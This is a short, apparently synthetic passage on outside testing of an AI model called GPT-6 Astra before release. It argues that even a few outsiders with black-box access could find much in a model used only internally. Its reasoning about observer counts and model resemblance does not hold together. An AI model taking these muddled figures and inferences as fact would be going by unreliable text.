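GPT-6 Astra had an estimated 74 outside observers before release, so it probably resembles the model that 20 people have already tested. Even ten people with a week of black-box access could find a lot in a model that a company uses only internally and that no outsider has seen.
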